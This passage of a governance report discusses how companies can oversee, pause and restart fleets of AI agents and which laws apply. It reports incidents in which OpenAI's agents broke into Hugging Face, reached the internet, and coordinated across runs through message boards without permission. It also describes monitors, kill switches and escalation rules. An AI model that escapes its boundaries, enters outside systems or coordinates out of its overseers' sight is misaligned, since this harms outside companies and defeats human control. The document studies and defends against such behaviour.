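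The conditions for returning to ordinary rules should include numbers, since people can argue for weeks about whether a concern is "serious". A unit where 1% of changes deserve blocking would exceed the limit of two in 50 by bad luck about once in six years, while a unit where 10% deserve it would exceed the limit in roughly nine months out of ten. The limit works only if the unit can't raise it itself, as JPMorgan's managers did with theirs.

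### A platform team, an officer or a committee

Someone outside the unit has to check that it follows its charter. Companies can give this job to a central platform team, an officer who sits with the unit, or a committee.

A central platform team runs the gateway, credentials and off switch that every unit must use. OpenAI's *Control Room* argues for this in its description of the company's new central system for tracking and stopping research runs. The system connects every research workload that uses a model, so a stop doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to build one in. Kaptein and Khan also argue for central control, in which they have a commercial interest. Once the gateway works, a platform team barely slows anyone, and it doesn't need the unit to succeed. But it sees commands and credentials rather than the purpose of the work, so it would notice 500 refunds in an hour without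 knowing whether the shop owed them.

The argument for putting an officer inside the unit is that the officer will understand its work. An officer who attends the unit's planning meetings, for example, knows about a refund campaign the day before it starts. Telukunta and colleagues cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's result that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of it. They also cite the management theorist Stafford Beer's view that every operating unit should contain the whole regulatory structure in miniature. Neither idea is specifically about risk officers, but both suggest that an overseer who doesn't understand the work will oversee it badly.

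The officer also works closely with people who want the run to continue, so the chief risk officer should set the officer's pay, decide promotions and arrange holiday cover. A new officer should take over every year or so. Even then, an officer who is close to the work can judge badly. JPMorgan's investment office had its own senior risk officer, who dismissed an accurate warning as garbage.

OpenAI uses a committee for its largest decisions. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees those decisions. A committee can weigh one unit's request against the interests of the whole company, and it leaves a record of who agreed to what. But the Safety Advisory Group only advises, so its independence depends on what leadership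 does with the advice.

Committees are also slow. If one meets monthly, a request waits two weeks on average. Telukunta and colleagues add that a review board's approval does not show whether its members can handle the range of behaviour the agents will produce.

| Arrangement | Speed | Independence from the unit | Knowledge of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central platform team | Fast once the gateway works | High | Good on systems, poor on purpose |
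| Officer inside the unit | Fast | Good at first, may fade | Best |
| Committee | Slow | High, if it can refuse | Mostly what the unit tells it |

No trial has compared a committee, a platform team and an officer, but they suit different decisions. A committee can grant and renew exemptions, which happens perhaps twice a year, but it can't judge an alert in the middle of the night. A platform team can enforce limits on every unit at once, but a company with a single exempt unit may struggle to justify the cost. Such a company would probably gain most from an officer with the power to pause the fleet, and could leave renewals to an existing risk committee.

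A large company can also have overlapping rulebooks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU's AI Act, overlaps with the Preparedness Framework and may define catastrophic risk differently. Where two sets of rules could apply, a charter should state which takes precedence.

### Triggers and decision rights

An escalation trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires staff to refer a matter to named people. Decision rights are a written statement of who may make which decisions. Without escalation triggers and decision rights, an engineer who finds something odd at night has to judge whether it matters and whether anyone will mind if they stop the agents.

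In its August technical report, OpenAI gave three examples of behaviour that might become triggers for escalation: trying to get around a boundary, coordinating across agents or runs without permission, and getting past another company's security controls. The message board that staff found on June 27 would have met the second, so they would have had to tell someone more senior even if they thought it harmless.

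The same report lists the decisions that need an owner, including pausing or ending a run, isolating systems, notifying those affected and approving a restart. All of this appears under "Changes made" headings, but much of it is in the future tense, so readers could mistake plans for existing rules.

OpenAI gave a newer account in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The table compares the August plans with what OpenAI had reported by November.

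| Rule | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notify staff within 30 minutes after monitoring surfaces a concern | In force, as a goal | Monitors caught a September breach within 15 minutes |
| Page staff day and night for the most severe alerts | In force | In force |
| Pause unless the paged teams can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In force, as an expectation | Staff took about 2.5 hours to stop the September run |
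| Stop a run automatically if nobody answers the page | In development | Work stops automatically if a model reaches the internet; no report of a general timer |
| One tool that can stop any research run | In development | In use |
| Severity levels that oblige staff to escalate | Planned | No report of completion |
| Named authority to pause, isolate and approve a restart | Planned, though paged staff could already end experiments | No report of completion |

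The rules also cover more work than they used to. In mid-August, OpenAI required the new monitoring for training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, a stronger model, OpenAI required it for all use with tools. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its frontier models that involved tools.

The finished parts are mostly technical, and the work still to be done is on who must inform whom and who decides, which is where OpenAI went wrong in June and July.

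### The slow part is deciding

On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it looked for the cause. It also added blocks in two independent layers.

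This was about half as long as the delay on July 19. But the 30-minute rule was presumably written for alerts such as a breach of network isolation, and if so, staff took about five times as long as it allows. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, also says that one of OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures was an alert that did not lead to the expected stop.

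OpenAI's Control Room halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. It acts when an agent requests its next step from the model, so an agent without permission receives no output. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores recent permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. If Control Room itself fails, frontier models in research also stop.

A faster switch would have made almost no difference on September 20, because people spent nearly all the time deciding whether to use it. The automatic stop matters more, because if it had worked that day, the agent would have had about 16 minutes instead of nearly three hours. OpenAI can automate this decision because its research models should never reach the internet, so nobody needs to weigh the context. The web shop could automatically stop any agent that touches payroll, but it would still need a person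 to judge an unusual run of refunds.

Cutting off a fleet's access to the model doesn't undo what its agents have done, and a script that an agent has already started may keep running. The person who stops the fleet should therefore also be able to withdraw its credentials.

A company also has to find everything it wants to stop. On July 23, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the Hugging Face attack. Six days later, they found another version that had little traffic and shut it down too. A central register of running agents makes such an oversight less likely.

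The only way to know how long a stop takes is to try one. Telukunta and colleagues recommend deliberately causing faults to check that safeguards work. Every quarter, the shop's head of security could send a realistic severe alert at an inconvenient hour, without warning the unit, and record how long the agents take to stop.

### Easy to pause, harder to restart

Many people should be able to pause a fleet, but few should be able to restart it. A mistaken pause loses some hours of work, whereas a mistaken restart can let the same agents back into the same systems, as OpenAI's restart did on July 7.

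After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its paused work one workload at a time and did not let even lower-risk hacking tests resume automatically. This kind of review is slow, but each approval covers a particular set of agents, tools and network connections.

For the web shop, the unit could fill in a restart form stating what happened, what has changed, whether similar alerts occurred in the previous two months, and whether the same agents will run again. The head of security should look up the earlier alerts instead of taking the unit's word for it. The form should also name the person who asked for the restart, since that person may be under pressure to deliver.

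### Who loses when a run stops

The people who can see a problem first often have the most to lose from stopping the unit. The unit loses results, its manager misses a deadline, and the accountable executive has to explain a smaller saving. Hugging Face would have gained most from an early stop at OpenAI, but it had no part in the decision.

These costs can be large. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. The company wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

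OpenAI had also paused internal access to a model built for long tasks, after employees saw it fail in ways that earlier tests had missed. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, quotes an OpenAI employee who was encouraged that the company had withdrawn a popular system "at expense to internal acceleration". thezvi agrees that the pause was a good sign, but worries that it was unusual enough to be noteworthy.

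A company can make stopping less painful for the person who orders it. Software can save each agent's work every few minutes, so a pause loses minutes of work instead of days. The company can pay for idle time from a central budget and move the unit's deadlines after any stop made in good faith, including one that proves unnecessary. It can also choose who waits longest. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its new, more secure environments first, so the people most likely to report a problem were not among the last to move.

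### Reporting past a manager

Beer proposed a channel that carries urgent warnings past the management hierarchy, unfiltered, to someone accountable. He called it "algedonic", from the Greek for pain and pleasure. The A-12 program had no such channel in practice, and a warning about its cost was cut to one page and then dropped from the agenda.

OpenAI has built a partial escalation process, which covers decisions about what to publish. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee may flag suspected misbehaviour by a model, and that an employee who wants to disclose a case but is overruled can take it to senior leadership. By November, the Safety Advisory Group was settling disagreements about publication.

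This helps an employee whose manager wants to keep quiet, but it helps much less if senior leadership wants to keep quiet. Some OpenAI investigators reportedly met resistance inside the company over the German wiki. An exempt unit's staff should therefore also be able to reach a board member, ideally the chair of the audit committee. Similarly, under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously report suspected breaches to the officer in charge of the policy, and Anthropic promised a route to the board for complaints about that officer.

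The reporting channel has to handle urgent warnings as well as complaints. An engineer who sees agents deleting data needs to reach someone who can stop them immediately, and an ethics hotline that replies within five working days is too slow for that.

### Telling the outside world

On September 16, OpenAI set targets for publishing incidents. Staff assign each case to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which usually involve other companies, take longer and have no fixed deadline.

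The most serious incidents will often fall on the track without a deadline, because an attack like the one on Hugging Face involves another company. OpenAI may issue a first notice before it finishes investigating, but legal and security obligations can delay the details. The clock also seems to start only when somebody flags a case. The earliest of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed that day dated from the previous October.

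OpenAI has two practices worth copying. It investigates failed safeguards whether or not they caused harm, and it looks for cases itself instead of waiting for employees to report them. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide standard for such disclosures exists. An ordinary company could use the same deadlines for telling affected customers and the accountable executive, though it doesn't need to publish every mistake its agents make.

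### Rules on internal use at AI laboratories

An AI laboratory's own employees may use a model months before the public does. In its November account, OpenAI describes the move from isolated research to everyday use by staff as a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before that move, a model must pass tests of its alignment and of how easily OpenAI can monitor it. Employees who use Codex normally may not turn off the second model that reviews risky actions.

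Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 to cover large-scale internal use of models that reach certain levels of ability in AI research. It promised to review a safety case for such use, as it already did before public releases. Anthropic's 2024 policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached certain levels of ability and included plans for pausing training.

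These documents mostly concern whether a laboratory may start using a model. Neither Google DeepMind's framework nor Anthropic's 2024 policy gave staff a deadline for stopping agents that were already misbehaving. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is therefore more useful to an exempt unit, even though OpenAI seems to have missed the deadline in September.

### Will false alarms wear the rule away?

The usual objection to a rule like OpenAI's is that most alarms will be false, and staff who stop work for nothing every week will soon clear alerts without reading them. The objection is serious, because doctors override many warnings and Knight's staff ignored 97 emails.

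Cost alone is a poor reason to drop the rule. If a half-hour pause costs the web shop's unit €180 in idle time, and letting a real incident continue costs €50,000, pausing is worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in about 280 is real. The rule would therefore pay for itself even if 99% of alarms were false.

But ten such alarms a day would take five hours of an eight-hour day, and the unit would find a way around them regardless of the arithmetic, so severe alerts have to be rare. Telukunta and colleagues describe a tiered approach in which software first tries to recover on its own, an AI model then investigates, and only the remaining cases reach a person. The shop can also pause only the agents involved, so that a false alarm about refunds doesn't interrupt the other 280.

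OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model makes false alarms less disruptive in another way. It pauses the session and alerts the user, who can review what happened and, as OpenAI explains, resume if the alarm was false. This is sensible for minor alerts but would be a mistake for severe ones, because the user is usually the person who most wants the work to continue.

If false alarms become too frequent, the company should keep the pause rule while it repairs the monitor. The unit may complain about a trigger, but someone outside the unit should decide whether to change it. That person should also reread a sample of dismissed alerts. If the average time to dismiss an alert falls from 12 minutes to 40 seconds while the alerts stay much the same, staff have probably stopped investigating them.

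### What the board should hear

A board can check whether the people who supervise the 300 agents are using their powers, even though it can't supervise the agents itself. Each quarter it should see a list of exempt units with their expiry dates, any limits that were raised, every stop and restart with the names of those who ordered them, and the alerts that did not lead to a stop. Suppose the web shop had 14 severe alerts in a quarter. Staff showed within 30 minutes that 11 were false, paused the agents in response to two, and left one unresolved past the deadline. The directors should spend most of their time on the unresolved alert.

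The officer or platform team should write the report, with the accountable executive's comments attached. If the executive writes it, the board may get the kind of assurance that Defense Secretary Cheney got about the A-12. The directors should also meet the officer at least once a year without the executive present.

The chair should hear within a day, rather than in the quarterly report, if an agent has harmed someone outside the company or entered a system that the charter puts out of bounds, or if the executive has restarted the fleet over the officer's objection.

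## What do laws and standards already require?

A company's legal duties still apply when its board exempts a unit from internal controls such as the weekly change meeting. Few of the relevant laws mention AI agents. Most require a result, such as reliable accounts or limits on trading, and let the company choose the controls that produce it. A unit can therefore often lawfully drop a control if the company can show that something else achieves the same result.

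### Listed companies and their accounts

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the managers of companies listed in the US to assess each year whether their controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls. Managers can't call the controls effective if they find a material weakness, a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the accounts.

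Under guidance the SEC issued in 2007, managers may have to assess controls on program changes and on access to programs and data if the accounts depend on those controls, though the act itself doesn't prescribe how companies run their software. An agent that can alter a billing system can alter the figures that end up in the accounts, so these controls cover its permissions and code changes.

Suppose the web shop with 300 repair agents is listed in New York and makes a yearly profit of €20 million before tax. Auditors often start by treating an error of about 5% of that profit, or €1 million, as significant. The unit's charter limits refunds to €2,000 a day, or €730,000 a year, so even a full year of wrong refunds would stay below €1 million. Wrong refunds also don't make the accounts false if the shop records them correctly. But the agents can change the code that calculates what customers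 owe. If a bug in that code made the accounts overstate revenue by €1 per order, the error would pass €1 million in about seven months at 200 orders an hour. For section 404, the agents' access to the code therefore matters more than their power to pay refunds.

Section 404 doesn't require a person to read every code change. The shop could rely on hidden tests and a daily comparison of orders with bank receipts, but it would need records showing that both worked all year.

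US securities law also forbids anyone to knowingly circumvent a company's internal accounting controls. An engineer who lends an agent an accounting password to avoid a slow approval may be breaking this law. Following properly approved alternative controls is not circumvention, so a team has good reason to get its exemption in writing.

### Brokers and banks

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. The SEC penalised Knight Capital under it in 2013. The rule requires automatic checks that block any order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, and any order that looks like a mistake because of its price, size or repetition. The firm must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

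These limits must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, mainly so that customers can't set their own. A limit that the broker's own agents can edit is still formally under the broker's control. But the rule also requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, and a broker would struggle to defend a limit that its trading agents could raise.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) comes closest to making the ordinary controls law. It has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies since January 2025. These companies must limit access to what approved tasks need, and must record, test, approve and verify all changes to their systems. More detailed rules under DORA require those who approve changes to be independent of those who request and carry them out. A bank could probably still let software approve minor changes,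 but it could hardly let one unit's agents approve each other's code, as Lauren Tan's agents do at SpaceXAI.

A financial firm must send its regulator a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The second limit prevents a firm from gaining time by delaying the classification.

US banking regulators have been more hesitant about agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies in April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls. The guidance isn't enforceable, though supervisors can still act against unsafe or unsound practices.

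Its idea of "effective challenge" would suit an agent unit anyway. The term means criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Gary Christle's office had the expertise and independence to challenge the A-12's cost figures, but lacked the standing.

In April the agencies also planned to ask for information about banks' use of agentic AI "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). They don't seem to have done so by early December. On November 4, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could get stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need more control than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents.

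Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have a list of questions, documents and risk tiers that their examiners may use. An examiner can therefore question a bank closely about its agent unit, although no US banking rule specifies how to run one.

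### The EU AI Act

Most of the EU AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. A fleet that repairs delivery software would not normally count as high-risk.

A company that uses a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, have competent people with real authority oversee the system, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the company has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must also tell employees before using such a system on them at work.

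These duties have not started yet. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, written in March 2026, gives August as their expected start date, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law dated July 8, postponed them. One reason was that the technical standards companies need weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses like hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

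Nearly every company that uses agents in the EU must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. The amended text of this requirement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds that a company does not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

A company that builds its own agent to rank job applicants has the supplier's duties under the act as well as the user's, because the act treats a company's own use of a system as putting it into service. A company can also become the supplier by giving a general-purpose agent that job. The 2026 amendment requires the original supplier to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out its product being turned into a high-risk system.

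The act excludes systems made solely for scientific research. It also excludes testing and development before a system's release, except for tests in real-world conditions. An introductory passage, which guides interpretation but isn't binding by itself, says the duties of general-purpose model developers shouldn't apply to a model they use only for internal processes, if these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

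OpenAI's evaluation agents plausibly fell under the act's research exclusion until they broke into Hugging Face. It is unclear whether an accidental break-in ends the exclusion, because the drafters were presumably thinking of planned tests.

### The largest AI developers

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), in force since January 2026, addresses internal use more directly. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

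The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that these large developers must publish a safety framework that covers extensive use of a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around internal oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that these summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

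The law's threshold for "catastrophic" risk excludes most of what goes wrong with agents. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the law sets no particular standard for managing such risks, only requiring developers to explain whether and how they do it.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), this includes a loss of control over a model or a theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if either causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so probably only the deception category could cover it, and lawyers could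 argue over whether it does. The message boards that OpenAI's staff saw in May probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give staff who work on these risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers. The developer must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is to require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

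The audits may be more useful than the faster reports. A company can report an incident only after recognising it as one, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in June. An auditor might find an alert that staff had wrongly dismissed, but would need access to their decisions, which METR and Redwood's investigators did not examine.

### Voluntary standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI, and outside bodies can certify that a company meets it. The company must set a policy, assess its risks, carry out internal audits and have senior managers review the results. But it chooses which parts of the business the certificate covers, so it could leave out an exempt unit. A customer who relies on a certificate should ask to see its scope.

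The certificate doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act either. Only the EU's own harmonised standards create a legal presumption that a high-risk system complies. According to the European Parliament, just one had been published by October 2026, and it covers quality management.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends keeping an inventory of AI systems and having a way to switch off any that behave unexpectedly. NIST doesn't certify companies against it.

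Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, launched in January 2026, is more useful for a fleet because it is specifically about agents. It recommends limiting agents' access before they start, naming the people responsible, and requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends checking that this oversight still works over time. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommends narrow access for agents.

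None of these documents is binding, but a court could compare a company's conduct with them when deciding whether the company took reasonable care, and an insurer could do the same when setting a premium.

### One unit under these rules

Suppose a broker listed in New York owns an investment firm in Dublin. The broker has a unit exempt from normal corporate controls, where eight people run 400 AI agents on models from an outside supplier. The agents repair the group's order router and accounting software, and rank applicants for jobs in Dublin.

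| Rule | Does it reach the unit? | Evidence the company must keep | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404 | Yes, through the accounting software | Support for managers' yearly assessment, such as records of access, tests and approvals | Damage that doesn't affect the accounts |
| Market access rule | Yes, through the order router | A written description of the controls, yearly reviews and the chief executive's certificates | Agents that can't affect orders |
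| DORA | Yes, for the systems the Dublin firm uses | Records of changes, access rules and incidents | Systems that only the American parent uses |
| EU AI Act | Staff literacy now; ranking applicants from December 2027 | No set record for literacy; from 2027, the ranking system's logs for at least six months | Most duties for the repair agents |
| US guidance for banks | No, because the broker isn't a bank | None | The whole unit |
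| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | No, because the company doesn't develop frontier models | None | The whole unit |
| ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's and Singapore's frameworks | Only if the company adopts them | For an ISO certificate, risk assessments and internal audits | Anything outside the chosen scope |

No rule in the table requires the company to tell outsiders that the unit has dropped human code review. None requires a register of all 400 agents or specifies how quickly someone must be able to stop them.

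The largest gap concerns harm to other companies. Suppose the broker's agents are looking for a missing software package and break into a supplier's server without disrupting the broker's own business. Nothing in the table clearly requires the broker to tell the supplier. The main US hacking offences apply only when someone intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and prosecutors would find that intent hard to prove if nobody at the broker wanted or expected the break-in. The supplier could sue for negligence, but it would first have to find out whose agents they were.

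An unlisted web shop with the same kind of fleet would have even fewer duties. The literacy duty would apply, and so would data protection law if the agents handled customers' details, but section 404, the market access rule and DORA would not.

### Are new duties needed?

*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have tools for checking that banks' AI systems operate safely. Existing duties also avoid relying on a definition of "agent" that might be out of date in two years. The EU had to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties before they began, which is a warning about detailed rules. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much and that the delay only bought time.

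Past failures also suggest that controls can fail even when rules require them. France already required independent checks on traders when Jérôme Kerviel made his bets, and Knight's chief executive had signed the certificate that the market access rule required. A new duty could likewise lead firms to sign another certificate but change little else.

Others think regulators have left too much to companies. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that US banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and that a group of attorneys general wants Congress to do the opposite. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out the rules for agents themselves. It also cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and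 2025. That figure is weak evidence about internal agents, because few companies used generative AI in 2021. Regulators themselves seem uneasy. Six people told Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, that banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

A better argument for new duties is that a company doesn't bear all the costs of its agents' mistakes. Suppose a break-in by the broker's agents would cost the broker $100,000 and the supplier $2 million. A $50,000-a-year monitoring system that cut the yearly chance of a break-in by four percentage points would save the broker an average of $4,000 a year and the supplier $80,000. Together the two companies would save more than the system costs, but the broker has no financial reason to buy it unless it expects to pay for the supplier's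 losses.

The threat of a lawsuit could give the broker that reason, but only if the supplier is likely to discover who was responsible. This is a good argument for a narrow duty to notify any outside company whose systems an agent has entered without permission. Such a duty would cost much less than licensing agent fleets or prescribing how companies review code, and it would apply to the unlisted web shop as well as OpenAI.

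A duty to report intrusions could also discourage companies from monitoring their agents, because a company that doesn't detect an intrusion has nothing to report. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by counting the deadline from when a company should reasonably have known about an intrusion, though courts would then have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable for a company with 400 agents.
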